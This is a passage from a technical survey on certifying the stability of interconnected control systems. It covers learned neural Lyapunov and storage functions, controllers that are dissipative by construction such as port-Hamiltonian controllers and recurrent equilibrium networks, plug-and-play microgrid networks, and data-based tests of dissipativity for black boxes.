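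$$\theta=\arccos\frac{\int\Delta u\cdot\Delta y\,dt}{\|\Delta u\|\,\|\Delta y\|},$$

and its mirror image below the real axis. All these points together form the graph. A gain bound puts it inside a disc around zero, and an input index of $\nu$, applied to differences, puts it to the right of the vertical line at $\nu$.

In negative feedback, the graph of one subsystem must stay a positive distance from the points $-1/z$, where $z$ runs over the graph of the other. The distance must also stay positive as the first graph is scaled down towards zero. In the running example, the double lag's graph lies to the right of the vertical line at $-k_2/8$, and the single lag's points $-1/z$ lie to the left of the vertical line at $-1/k_1$. The gap between the two lines is $1/k_1-k_2/8$, the same number that the index proof depended on.

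The scaling argument requires both subsystems to be stable, which excludes controllers with an integrator. Chen and colleagues allow one subsystem to be unstable by replacing the scaling with another gradual path from a loop known to be stable. The stable subsystem must then meet an extra smoothness condition, which for linear subsystems is just a finite gain. The main obstacle is still constructing the graph, which Chen and colleagues describe as challenging for general systems. For an opaque neural controller, each pair of test inputs gives only one point of the graph and its mirror image, but the certificate requires the boundary of the whole region.

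## Learning Lyapunov and storage functions for each subsystem

Every composition condition so far assumes a known local function or supply rate. Engineers can compute one for linear subsystems, but there is no general method for nonlinear subsystems. Several research groups therefore train a neural network to represent a function $V_\theta(x)$, adjusting the weights $\theta$ until the function meets the required conditions.

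### Training, counterexamples and retraining

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the current function violates the conditions. Grüne, who trains a Lyapunov function for a whole system, draws random states and penalizes any amount by which

$$\nabla V_\theta(x)\cdot f(x)+|x|^2$$

exceeds zero. A similar penalty keeps $V_\theta$ between two multiples of $|x|^2$, so that it is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. The loss is zero only if every sampled state meets the conditions.

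A zero loss is still not a proof, because the function may fail between the samples. One of Grüne's examples is the system

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=-x_1-10x_2^2,\qquad\frac{dx_2}{dt}=-2x_2 .$$

The candidate $x_1^2+x_2^2$ decreases along trajectories at every non-zero state with $|x_2|\le0.28$, so samples from that strip show no violation. At $(-1,1)$, however, it increases at a rate of 14. Adding $13x_2^4$ gives a function whose derivative along trajectories is at most $-|x|^2$ everywhere.

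Denser sampling would soon expose the bad candidate in a system with two states, but with many states a violation may be confined to a very small part of the region. If it occupies a millionth of the volume, 10,000 random samples will all miss it 99 per cent of the time.

Counterexample-guided training therefore adds a solver, a program that searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver finds one, that state is added to the training data and training resumes. If the solver proves that none exists, the function satisfies the conditions throughout the region. The loop may also run forever, either because the neural network is too small or because the subsystem lacks the property, and the engineer can't determine which from the counterexamples alone.

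### Why splitting the function helps

The size of the neural network is a problem even before verification. Grüne cites a classical result that approximating an arbitrary smooth function of $n$ states to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n}$ neurons. Far fewer are enough if the Lyapunov function is a sum of local functions of at most $d$ states each, as it is under his small-gain condition. The neural network can then consist of separate blocks, one per subsystem. There are at most $n$ blocks, and each has to be accurate to $\varepsilon/n$, which takes on the order of $(n/\varepsilon)^d$ neurons. The total is on the order of

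$$n\left(\frac n\varepsilon\right)^d=n^{d+1}\varepsilon^{-d}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and two-state subsystems, going from 10 to 20 states multiplies this number by 8 and the general number by ten billion. The size of the largest subsystem remains in the exponent, so splitting the system helps only if every subsystem is small.

In Grüne's largest test, a random change of coordinates mixed the states of five two-state subsystems. Training took 266 seconds on a laptop and recovered a suitable split, although the only information the program had about the split was the number of subsystems and their maximum size. Grüne did not verify the learned function, and writes that rigorous checks in high dimensions will need new methods. Training used the equations of the whole system, so if the subsystems had separate owners, they would have had to pool their models.

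### NeurISS and its training loss

The method of Zhang and colleagues, NeurISS, trains a function $V_i(x_i)$ and a controller $u_i=\pi_i(x_i)$ for each subsystem, and both depend only on that subsystem's own state. The functions must satisfy

$$V_i\ge\chi_i\max_jV_j\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\nabla V_i\cdot f_i\le-\alpha_iV_i ,$$

where $j$ runs over the neighbours of subsystem $i$, $\chi_i$ is a gain, and $\alpha_i$ is a positive decay rate. This is the ISS-Lyapunov condition with the neighbours' functions as the input. Gains below 1 make a central small-gain test unnecessary, and NeurISS guarantees them by writing each gain as a sigmoid,

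$$\chi_i=\frac1{1+e^{-k_i}},$$

which lies between 0 and 1 for any value of the trainable number $k_i$.

The implication itself is harder to train. It holds at a given state if $V_i$ is below the threshold or if $V_i$ falls fast enough, and either is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues define a penalty for each condition,

$$L_A=\max\{0,\;V_i-\chi_i\max_jV_j+\epsilon_A\},\qquad L_B=\max\{0,\;\nabla V_i\cdot f_i+\alpha_iV_i+\epsilon_B\},$$

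with small margins $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$, and minimize a weighted sum of the two. The sum is zero only if both conditions hold, which is more than the implication requires. In fact it can't be zero for all subsystems at once. In any joint state, the subsystem with the largest $V_i$ is above its threshold because its gain is below 1, so its $L_A$ is positive however fast $V_i$ falls. The loss therefore encourages the implication, but its final value can't show whether the implication holds. The product $L_AL_B$ would not have this defect, since it vanishes as soon as either factor does.

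Two more loss terms push $V_i$ to zero at the goal and keep the learned controller close to a conventional one. All the terms have tunable weights, so a lower total loss can also come from better imitation of the conventional controller.

Zhang and colleagues compared NeurISS with other controllers on four small tasks, using the total reward collected in simulation.

| Task | NeurISS | LYPPO | Best other method |
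|---|---|---|---|
| five microgrids | 2,027 | 2,235 | 1,971 |
| voltage control in a distribution grid | 2,484 | 1,086 | 2,252 |
| five trucks in a platoon | 2,055 | 707 | 1,979 |
| four drones in formation | 1,714 | 41 | 1,549 |

LYPPO is a reinforcement learning method that also learns one Lyapunov function for the whole system. It performed best on the five microgrids. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its reward for fast convergence, which NeurISS lacks. They think LYPPO did badly with trucks and drones because a correct Lyapunov function for the whole system is harder to find there, and an incorrect one misguides the controller.

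### From five trucks to a hundred

Each truck's condition involves only that truck and the trucks directly in front of and behind it. In the five-truck platoon, the three middle trucks share one function and one controller. In a platoon of 100, every truck from the second to the 99th has the same arrangement of neighbours as those three, so its condition is a copy of one from the small platoon. Zhang and colleagues prove that the certificate carries over without retraining, provided that every subsystem in the large network matches one in the small network, with the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours.

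Small differences are allowed if the equations depend linearly on an uncertain parameter, such as the speed of the leading truck. If one set of functions meets the conditions at the lowest and highest speeds, it also meets them at every speed in between.

In simulation, the controllers trained on 5 trucks and 4 drones worked for 100 trucks and 100 drones, with tracking errors up to 75 per cent lower than those of reinforcement learning controllers. Training a centralized controller for 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours.

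These tests give evidence about the controllers but don't establish that the certificates are valid. The theorem transfers a proof only if the conditions hold at every state of the small network. Zhang and colleagues checked them only at sampled states, so they call their functions "only candidate" ISS-Lyapunov functions. A violation that the samples missed would carry over to all the middle trucks.

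### Storage functions checked by a solver

Jena and colleagues use dissipativity instead of ISS and add a solver. Their subsystems are microgrids, small local grids with their own generators and loads. Each microgrid has a neural storage function $V_i$ and a quadratic supply rate $w_i$. The loss penalizes the amount by which $\nabla V_i\cdot f_i$ exceeds $w_i$ at sampled states and port inputs. The solver dReal, which handles nonlinear formulas over real numbers, then searches for counterexamples.

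The neighbours affect this local problem only through the port input $u_i$. In the largest test, dReal therefore searched over two states and two inputs per microgrid, whereas a Lyapunov function for the whole network would depend on ten states.

The supply rates also have to pass the network LMI. Jena and colleagues coordinate them with ADMM, the exchange of proposals between the owners and a coordinator. In each round, the owners can train and check their new storage functions in parallel. Three or four rounds were enough in the tests, but the usual convergence proofs for ADMM assume convex subproblems, and training a neural storage function is nonconvex. On a larger network, ADMM could need many more rounds or fail to converge.

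Jena and colleagues measured success by the estimated region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the network returns to equilibrium:

- With three microgrids, the region was much larger than the one from quadratic Lyapunov functions, but smaller than the one from a neural Lyapunov function trained centrally.
- With four microgrids and a more nonlinear voltage controller, verification of the central function did not finish.
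- With five microgrids on a standard 123-node test grid, it again did not finish. The distributed method took 1,679 seconds, or 1,383 seconds when it also trained a local feedback controller for each microgrid.

The local controllers enlarged the region in all three tests. With four microgrids, the learned function without them did about as well as a quadratic function with a conventional local controller, so its advantage came from the local controllers.

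### What the solver check leaves out

The network LMI requires linear coupling between subsystems, but the power between two microgrids depends on the sine or cosine of the difference between their voltage angles. Jena and colleagues replace this relation with its linear approximation at the equilibrium. On a lossless line whose ends have equal angles at equilibrium, the approximation overstates the power by 19 per cent when the angles differ by 1 radian. For the three-microgrid test, they also plot the derivative of $V$ with the original nonlinear coupling and find it negative. The plots show only two-dimensional slices of the state space, so they support the result but don't prove it for the other states.

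The solver also skips small values to avoid numerical problems near the equilibrium. In the three-microgrid test it searched only where $|x_i|^2$ and $|u_i|^2$ are both between 0.05 and 0.8, so it skipped every angle deviation below 0.22 radians. This excludes far more than a small ball around the joint equilibrium, because the local inequalities can be summed only where they hold for all the microgrids at once. If the three angles are spread evenly up to the limit of 0.89 radians, 58 per cent of the joint states have at least one angle in the skipped range. The published plots of the regions of attraction hold the remaining microgrids at their set-points, so every state in those plots has at least one angle in the skipped range.

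Much of the gap looks avoidable. The numerical trouble arises where both sides of the inequality approach zero, which normally happens only when $x_i$ and $u_i$ are both small. The solver could search the states where only one of them is small, and a linear analysis could cover the rest.

Jena and colleagues also claim that $V$ strictly decreases, but they define dissipativity with $\le$ and allow the matrix in the LMI to have zero eigenvalues, which proves only that $V$ never increases. The pair of integrators that oscillates forever satisfies both non-strict conditions, so strict decrease doesn't follow from them. The solver check partly fixes this because it treats equality as a violation. If it finds no counterexample, $\nabla V_i\cdot f_i$ is strictly below $w_i$ throughout the searched range. Assuming linear coupling, this proves that $V$ strictly decreases while all the microgrids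 are inside that range, but not in the part the search skips, which every trajectory must enter before it settles.

Finally, they define the region of attraction as a ball in which $V$ decreases. If $V$ is steeper in some directions than in others, a trajectory can leave this ball while $V$ is still decreasing. Grüne's definition is safer because it uses a level set of $V$ that fits inside the checked region, and a trajectory can't cross a level set outwards while $V$ is decreasing.

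### Verified certificates for larger networks

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, combine solver checks with transfer between networks. Their goal is string stability, which means that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one subsystem to the next, for instance when the first car in a line brakes. In discrete time, they require

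$$V_i(t+1)\le\sum_j\gamma_{ij}V_j(t)+\psi|d_i(t)|,\qquad\sum_j\gamma_{ij}\le1-\eta ,$$

where $j$ runs over subsystem $i$ and its neighbours, $d_i$ is the disturbance, and $\eta$ is a positive margin. Without disturbances, the largest $V_i$ then shrinks by at least the factor $1-\eta$ at every step, however many subsystems there are. During training, the program rescales each row of gains to sum to exactly $1-\eta$, so no central test is necessary.

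The method adds 20 slightly perturbed copies of each counterexample to the training data, so that the neural network learns the region around it. The loop finished after two iterations for vehicles, three for drones and six for microgrids. To handle large networks, the method groups subsystems that have the same dynamics and the same arrangement of neighbours, and verifies one subsystem from each group. The total times include training, and the time limit was four hours.

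| Network | Everything retrained and verified | Representatives only | Verification part of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 vehicles | 1,773 s | 1,108 s | 41 s |
| 50 vehicles | over 4 hours | 1,108 s | 47 s |
| 6 drones | over 4 hours | 1,200 s | 785 s |
| 20 drones | over 4 hours | 1,210 s | 791 s |
| 10 microgrids | over 4 hours | 920 s | 521 s |
| 50 microgrids | over 4 hours | 1,051 s | 614 s |

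The times hardly grow with the size of the network because the number of distinct neighbourhoods stays the same. For a network of 50 different products, the full-retraining column is the relevant one, and there even six drones exceeded the limit.

Extending a verified network can take less computation when the old subsystems don't react to the new ones, as in a line of cars whose drivers look only ahead. The old certificates then stay valid, and only the added part must be checked. Attaching five vehicles to a verified group of five cut the verification time from 236 to 61 seconds, but the total fell only from 1,868 to 1,653 seconds because training took most of the time.

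In a simulated platoon with large, slow speed changes, the original learned controller amplified the speed error by a factor of up to 4.61 from one vehicle to the next. The factor was 1.12 for a controller trained with the NeurISS approach and 0.993 for the verified controller. NeurISS was not designed for string stability, so this amplification doesn't contradict its theorem.

Zhou and colleagues do not assume that the equations are known. They train a neural model of each subsystem and verify the certificate on that model, with an extra margin $\delta_i$ for the model's error:

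$$V_i(t+1)\le\sum_j\gamma_{ij}V_j(t)+\psi|d_i(t)|-\delta_i .$$

The condition with the margin $\delta_i$ cannot hold at the equilibrium, because with no disturbance and all the functions at zero, the right-hand side is $-\delta_i$, and $V_i$ can't be negative. A solver can therefore confirm it only away from the equilibrium. If the model satisfies the condition without the margin, the real subsystems satisfy it with an error of at most $\delta_i$ added to the right-hand side. The largest $V_i$ then ends up no higher than the largest $\delta_i$ divided by $\eta$, so the network settles near the equilibrium but need not reach it.

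Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, extend the approach to robots whose neighbours change as they move, and add barrier functions, which prove that the robots avoid collisions. Their stability condition bounds the growth of each $V_i$ by a weighted sum over the current neighbours:

$$\frac{dV_i}{dt}\le\lambda_{ii}V_i+\sum_{j\text{ near }i}\lambda_{ij}V_j ,$$

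where $\lambda_{ij}\ge0$ for $j\ne i$. When a robot moves out of range, its term disappears from the sum. Since that term was never negative, the bound with all the robots included remains valid. The matrix of all the weights must have only eigenvalues with negative real parts, and one such matrix covers every arrangement of neighbours.

Verification remains the bottleneck. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) speeds it up with GPUs and includes a ring of coupled subsystems among its examples, but describes high-dimensional verification as an open challenge for the field. Polynomials are an alternative where the equations allow them. *Automated Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions for Multi-Agent Systems under Jointly Connected Topology* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses convex optimization to find polynomial Lyapunov functions that prove agreement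 among a group of agents, including cases where no quadratic Lyapunov function exists.

### What the owners must know about each other

NeurISS needs the equations of every subsystem, including how the neighbours' states enter them, and it trains all the functions together with a single loss. This is easy if one company builds all the trucks, but competing manufacturers would have to share their models or run the training jointly.

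The method of Jena and colleagues is better suited to subsystems with different owners, because each owner needs only its own equations and discloses only a supply rate. But a buyer who wants to repeat the dReal check needs the vendor's equations or an auditor with access to them.

When a subsystem's equations are unknown, a learned model can replace them only with additional information. The margin $\delta_i$ in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 method depends on the model's largest error over a grid of states, neighbours' states and disturbances, and on a limit, assumed known, on how sharply the real response can change between grid points. With ten values per coordinate, a grid has 100,000 points for five coordinates and ten billion for ten. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) also addresses systems without a known model,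 using incremental ISS.

An opaque controller with memory poses another difficulty besides the size of the grid. Measuring the error at a grid point requires setting the subsystem's internal state and observing the next one, and someone with access only to the port can do neither.

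## Neural controllers that are dissipative by construction

When a function fails verification after training, the engineer has to retrain it. Several groups avoid this by restricting the weights so that a network has the required property when training ends, or even at every step. They start from simple bounds on the activation functions.

### From activation functions to a matrix inequality

The activation function ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at $\pm1$. Both graphs lie between the horizontal axis and the line $w=v$, so a neuron with input $v$ and output $w=\phi(v)$ satisfies the sector bound

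$$w\,(v-w)\ge0 .$$

The slopes of both curves also lie between 0 and 1, so the differences between any two operating points satisfy the slope bound $\Delta w\,(\Delta v-\Delta w)\ge0$. Junnarkar and colleagues use only the sector bound of each neuron. The rest of the controller is linear. They describe the nonlinear or uncertain parts of the plant with similar inequalities, which are a form of IQC.

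The smallest example is the plant $dx/dt=-x+u$ with a one-neuron controller $u=b\,\phi(cx)$. Take $V=px^2$ with $p>0$, and add the sector bound with a weight $\lambda>0$. $V$ never increases if

$$2px(-x+bw)+2\lambda w(cx-w)\le0\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }w,$$

which is the matrix inequality

$$\begin{pmatrix}-2p&pb+\lambda c\\pb+\lambda c&-2\lambda\end{pmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

Suitable $p$ and $\lambda$ exist exactly when $bc\le1$. This condition is tight for tanh, because small deviations grow once $bc$ exceeds 1. A gain bound would also reject large negative values of $bc$, which are harmless here.

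If the weights $b$ and $c$ are also unknown, the inequality contains the products $pb$ and $\lambda c$ and is no longer linear. Replacing these products with new variables $q=pb$ and $r=\lambda c$ makes it an LMI in $p$, $\lambda$, $q$ and $r$, and the weights are then $b=q/p$ and $c=r/\lambda$. Junnarkar and colleagues use a larger version of this change of variables for controllers with as many internal states as the plant. They prove that, for a fixed description of the plant and a fixed supply rate, it excludes no controller that satisfies the original inequality. The conservatism comes from the sector bounds, which cover every curve between the axis and the line, not just tanh.

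### Projection after each training step

Reinforcement learning changes the weights without regard to the LMI, so Junnarkar and colleagues correct them after each step:

1. The learning algorithm updates the weights to increase the reward.
2. A solver looks for a storage function and neuron multipliers that certify the new weights. If it finds them, training continues.
3. Otherwise, a first projection finds the nearest point that satisfies the LMI in the new variables. This point supplies a storage function and multipliers, and a second projection finds the nearest weights that they certify.

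The method was tested on an inverted pendulum, a 0.15 kg mass on a 0.5 m arm, with a controller of two internal states and 16 neurons. The reward penalized only the motor torque, so two unconstrained networks learned to output zero, and the pendulum fell. The constrained network kept it upright with about a tenth of the torque penalty of a linear controller trained under the same constraint, but took longer to settle. The proof uses a sector bound on the sine term in the pendulum's equation. That bound holds only for angles within $\pm\pi$, so the proof covers only starting states from which the pendulum stays in that range.

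In the second test, a cart carries a flexible rod 1 m long. The certificate uses a simpler model with a rigid rod and an uncertain block large enough to cover the flexible rod. The certificate limits the $L_2$ gain from a disturbance force to the cart's position and velocity to about 0.99. The constrained network earned far more reward than the linear controller and nearly as much as the same network without constraints. The unconstrained networks again failed to stabilize the system, because their reward came largely from keeping the force small.

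Junnarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the projection with a penalty on violations of the inequality. This worked about as well on the pendulum, but on the rod, a penalty strong enough for the final controllers to pass the check reduced the reward to about a quarter.

The computation needed for the projection grows with the sixth power of the number of plant states plus neurons, so going from 16 to 32 neurons on the pendulum multiplies it by roughly 45. The larger network also performed worse, with a normalized cost of 0.27 instead of 0.05, which Junnarkar and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Projecting only at every 20th step saves time but raised the normalized cost from 0.02 to 0.23. Each normalized cost is an average of three training runs.

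The certificate covers the plant and controller as one subsystem. The LMI doesn't require the controller to be stable or dissipative by itself, so the proof doesn't apply if the same controller is connected to a different plant. The proof also assumes continuous time, and Junnarkar and colleagues note that discretization removes the guarantee in their simulations.

### Adjusting the weights after training

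Solving the matrix inequality only once, after ordinary training, would avoid the repeated projections. Xu and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, do this for a neural model of a plant and leave controllers to future work. They train the model without constraints, then find the smallest change to the weights that satisfies the inequality. Finally, they fix the weights and retrain only the biases (the constants added to each neuron's input) on new data.

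The last step can't undo the second, because the inequality uses only slope bounds. If two inputs $z_a$ and $z_b$ enter a layer with weights $W$ and bias $\beta$, the difference between the neuron inputs is

$$(Wz_b+\beta)-(Wz_a+\beta)=W(z_b-z_a),$$

and the bias cancels. A certificate that compares pairs of trajectories therefore holds for any bias.

Their test system was a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The first model fitted the data closely but failed the inequality. Changing its 128 weights by a total distance of 1.44 was reportedly enough to pass, and retraining the biases restored the fit. However, this doesn't prove passivity, because Xu and Sivaranjani define dissipativity without a storage function and require the supply to be non-negative at every moment. Their output is the state, so two trajectories can have states that differ by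 $+1$ while their inputs differ by $-1$, and the product of these differences is negative. No such system can meet this definition of passivity, whatever its weights. Adjusting the weights and biases separately is still useful, but it needs an inequality that includes a storage function.

### Port-Hamiltonian controllers

A free parametrization needs no correction, because every value of the trainable parameters gives a network with the required property. The simplest building blocks are functions such as $e^d$, which is positive for any real number $d$, and $A-A^\top$, which is skew-symmetric for any square matrix $A$. Ordinary gradient descent can then train $d$ and $A$ without constraints.

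Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Neural Distributed Controllers with Port-Hamiltonian Structures*, build a controller from such parts. Its internal state is $\xi$, and a neural network represents its stored energy $H(\xi)$, called the Hamiltonian. With port input $u$ and output $y$, the controller is

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt}=(J-\Lambda-\alpha I)\,\nabla H(\xi)+Gu,\qquad y=G^\top\nabla H(\xi).$$

The skew-symmetric matrix $J$ moves energy between internal states, the positive diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ dissipates it, and $G$ connects the states to the port. The number $\alpha$ adds damping. Differentiating the stored energy gives

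$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\nabla H^\top(\Lambda+\alpha I)\nabla H+u\cdot y ,$$

because the term with $J$ vanishes. The output satisfies $|y|^2\le g\,|\nabla H|^2$, where $g$ is the largest eigenvalue of $GG^\top$. Choosing $\alpha=\varepsilon g$ therefore makes the damping term at least $\varepsilon|y|^2$, and

$$\frac{dH}{dt}\le u\cdot y-\varepsilon|y|^2 .$$

The controller is output strictly passive with gain at most $1/\varepsilon$ for every choice of the weights. The Hamiltonian must be differentiable and grow without limit in every direction, but it need not be quadratic or convex.

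Unlike the projection method, this construction certifies the controller alone. The designer needs to know only that the counterpart is passive or that its gain is below $\varepsilon$, and does not need a model of it. The converse theorems show that output strict passivity is the right requirement when the counterpart is passive but otherwise unknown.

The structure does limit what the controller can learn. If the input is a constant $\bar u$ and the state settles, setting the derivative to zero gives

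$$\nabla H=(\Lambda+\alpha I-J)^{-1}G\bar u,\qquad \bar y=G^\top(\Lambda+\alpha I-J)^{-1}G\bar u .$$

The steady-state output does not depend on the Hamiltonian, so it is always a linear function of the input. Training can shape the transient in complicated ways, but it can't produce a controller that ignores small constant errors and corrects large ones.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

The other main family is the recurrent equilibrium network (REN). Like the controllers of Junnarkar and colleagues, a REN combines a linear system with a layer of neurons. The neurons can feed one another within a single time step, so the network solves an equation for their values, and the solution is the "equilibrium" in the name. *Optimal distributed control with stability guarantees by training a network* (Saccani, Massai and colleagues, 2024) describes a smooth function that turns any values of the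 trainable parameters and any prescribed gain $\gamma$ into the matrices of a REN whose gain is at most $\gamma$.

RENs include ordinary feedforward and recurrent networks as special cases, but Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate point out that a REN's storage function is always quadratic and that the parametrization can't set chosen blocks of the matrices to zero. A distributed controller needs those zero blocks when some subsystems don't communicate. In the port-Hamiltonian controller, $G$ can have any pattern of zeros. Both families use fixed supply rates, whereas Wang and colleagues use state-dependent ones.

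### Joining certified networks

Connecting several RENs with bounded gains can still produce an unstable network. Massai, Saccani and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained learning of networked nonlinear systems via free parametrization*, therefore compute the local gains from the gain that they want for the whole. The wiring is $u=My+d$, and the required bound on the gain from $d$ to $y$ is $\gamma_M$. For subsystem $i$, let $r_i$ be the largest sum of absolute values in its rows of $M$, which describe incoming signals, and let $c_i$ be the largest sum in its columns, which describe outgoing ones. Their formula is

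$$\gamma_i^2=\frac1{1+c_i+z_i^2}\cdot\frac{\gamma_M^2}{1+r_i\gamma_M^2},$$

where $z_i$ is a free trainable number. A second set of free numbers determines the REN with this gain.

The proof starts from the network LMI and uses a sufficient test that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This test makes the formula local but conservative. For two subsystems in negative feedback and $\gamma_M=1$, the formula allows local gains up to 0.5, the same limit obtained by bounding the signal around the loop. For $\gamma_M=25$, it allows only 0.71, although 0.96 would be safe.

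Massai and colleagues used the formula to learn a model of three connected water tanks. Three RENs connected in the same way as the tanks predicted new data better than a single REN or an ordinary recurrent network, and had fewer trainable parameters.

### A certified loop with an uncertified controller

Saccani, Massai and colleagues turned this construction into a controller in 2024. They assume that a model of the plant is available and that the plant is already stable, perhaps because a simpler controller stabilizes it. The new controller compares each measured state with the model's prediction and passes the difference, called the residual, to a network of RENs. If the model is exact, the residual equals the outside disturbance whatever the controller does. The RENs then receive no feedback from their own outputs, so the loop is stable for any finite gain.

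Take the plant $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t+w_t$, where $w_t$ is the disturbance, and let the RENs be a single factor $r$:

$$u_t=r\,(x_t-0.5x_{t-1}-u_{t-1}).$$

The bracket equals $w_{t-1}$, so the loop is stable for every $r$. But the controller alone is unstable for $r=2$. If its sensor sticks at zero, the equation becomes $u_t=-2u_{t-1}$, and the action doubles in magnitude at every step. The controller therefore has no finite gain at its port, even though the closed loop has one. This means that a proof about the RENs inside a controller is not a local certificate for the controller.

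The guarantee also weakens when the model is wrong. If the true coefficient is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the residual contains an extra $0.1x_{t-1}$, which closes the loop again, and the loop becomes unstable when $r$ exceeds 4.

In return, the method gains expressiveness. With an exact model, every controller that stabilizes the plant can take this form, so any restrictions come from the RENs and the gain the engineer allows them.

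### Subsystems that join and leave

*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) extends this design to networks whose members change. Each subsystem has a local REN that receives its own residual and signals from its neighbours. The whole network of RENs must have a gain of at most $\gamma_R$, and the paper gives two free parametrizations that ensure this.

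The neighbour-based parametrization extends the formula of Massai and colleagues to inputs that carry only neighbours' signals. Each local gain depends only on the strength of the subsystem's own links. The network-norm parametrization instead uses the norm $\|M\|$ of the whole wiring matrix, which is the most that the links can amplify all the signals together. If each REN's output serves directly as one control signal, as in the paper's tests, the largest common local gain that this second version allows is

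$$\frac{\gamma_R}{1+\gamma_R\|M\|} .$$

Neither version is always better. In the paper's example with two subsystems, with one of the free parameters fixed, the network-norm version allows a local gain of 0.46 for both subsystems, while the neighbour-based version allows 0.37 and 0.38. With the best parameters for each version, the network-norm version allows 0.58 for both, while the neighbour-based version allows 0.53 for one and 0.63 for the other.

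The neighbour-based version has an advantage when the network changes. If every link has strength 1 and $\gamma_R$ is at least 1, a subsystem with $n$ neighbours may have a local gain of up to $1/\sqrt{n(n+1)}$. Suppose a sixth subsystem joins the paper's test network and connects to subsystems 1 and 5. Subsystem 1 goes from two neighbours to three, so its limit drops from 0.41 to 0.29. Subsystem 5 goes from one to two, so its limit drops from 0.71 to 0.41. These two must recompute their gains, while subsystems 2, 3 and 4 stay the same. Neither has to be retrained, because the REN parametrization converts their trained parameters into matrices with the new gain.

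When a subsystem leaves, its neighbours' limits rise. The paper's procedure recomputes their gains, although the old gains would still satisfy the inequality. Either way, the neighbours must update the models that produce their residuals.

With the network-norm version, every subsystem may have to update after a change, unless the engineers have chosen a bound on $\|M\|$ that covers all expected configurations. The paper compares the two versions for the six-member network at $\gamma_R=1$, where the largest common local gain is 0.289 for the neighbour-based version and 0.295 for the network-norm version. But the simulations use $\gamma_R=25$. With links of strength 1, the formula above then gives 0.41, while the neighbour-based limit stays at 0.289, so local updating can reduce the permitted gain much more than the comparison suggests.

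### What the guarantee assumes about the plant

The plug-and-play theorem covers only the neural layer. It assumes that the existing controllers keep the plant stable before and after every permitted change, and that an admission procedure rejects destabilizing changes. Whether a new subsystem is compatible with the network therefore still depends on a certificate for the existing controllers, such as passivity.

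The local model describes only the subsystem and its links, and takes the neighbours' states as measured inputs. A neighbour's internal equations can therefore remain private, but its states must be shared and its REN must satisfy the gain limit.

For imperfect models, Saccani and colleagues prove a small-gain condition,

$$\gamma_\Delta(\gamma_F+1)\gamma_R<1,$$

where $\gamma_\Delta$ bounds the model error and $\gamma_F$ is the gain of the plant. In the one-state example with the wrong coefficient, this certifies values of $r$ up to 2.86, compared with the true limit of 4. Lowering $\gamma_R$ buys tolerance to model error at the price of a weaker neural layer.

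### The microgrid simulation

The test network is a direct-current microgrid with up to six generators, each connected through a converter. Passivity-based controllers keep it stable, and the neural layer is meant to reduce voltage swings. For each generator, a REN with six internal states and six neurons sets the size of the correction. A second small network determines the correction's direction by scaling it by a factor between $-1$ and 1. The factor can't increase the gain, so the certificate still holds.

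Saccani and colleagues compared the grid with and without the neural layer over the 0.4 seconds after each of three events.

| Event | Reduction in peak voltage deviation | Reduction in total squared voltage error |
|---|---|---|
| generator 6 joins | 60.1% | 15.3% |
| load increases | 59.1% | 76.1% |
| generator 3 leaves | 56.4% | 72.4% |

They trained all the controllers centrally on several configurations, including generators that might join later. The results therefore don't show how well the neural layer performs when an unforeseen generator joins, although the stability theorem would still apply. The paper also proves that neighbours could train the controllers by exchanging messages if the RENs respond with a delay of at least one step and the cost function splits into local terms. The simulation compares the neural controllers only with the existing ones, so it doesn't measure how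 much the gain limit reduces performance.

The robustness check passes easily, with a product of about 0.0085 for $\gamma_R=25$. The check applies only while every voltage stays within 10 V of its reference. Saccani and colleagues confirmed this for the simulated trajectories but did not prove it in general. The model error is also unusually small, because the controller's model is a linear approximation of the simulated equations with the same parameters.

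The condition would be harder to meet on a real grid. With $\gamma_R=25$ and the reported plant gain of 14.26, $\gamma_\Delta$ must stay below about 0.0026. One volt across a converter inductance of 1.2 mH changes the current by 0.042 A in one simulation step of 50 microseconds. If the model's inductance value is off by 10 per cent, the prediction is wrong by about 0.004 A per volt, which exceeds the limit. The loop might still be stable, but the condition would no longer prove it, and the engineer would have to lower $\gamma_R$ or measure the inductance more accurately.

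## Testing dissipativity of a black box from data

A buyer who can't see inside a product can still apply signals to its port and record the response. If the product is linear, one short recording can be enough to prove a gain bound or passivity. If it is nonlinear, the proof needs further assumptions that can't be obtained from the recording.

### What one recording of a linear subsystem contains

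Sums, multiples and delayed copies of a linear time-invariant subsystem's responses are also responses. An engineer can therefore cut one recording into overlapping windows of $L$ samples and combine them with any weights to get new input-output pairs that the subsystem could produce. Whether these combinations include every possible pair of that length depends on how varied the recorded input was.

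The standard measure of variety is persistency of excitation. For a subsystem with one input, the windows of $K$ input samples form the columns of a Hankel matrix,

$$H_K(u)=\begin{pmatrix}u_0&u_1&\cdots&u_{N-K}\\u_1&u_2&\cdots&u_{N-K+1}\\\vdots&\vdots&&\vdots\\u_{K-1}&u_K&\cdots&u_{N-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input is persistently exciting of order $K$ if the rows of this matrix are linearly independent. A constant input reaches only order 1 and a sine wave only order 2, while a random signal generally reaches the highest order its length allows.

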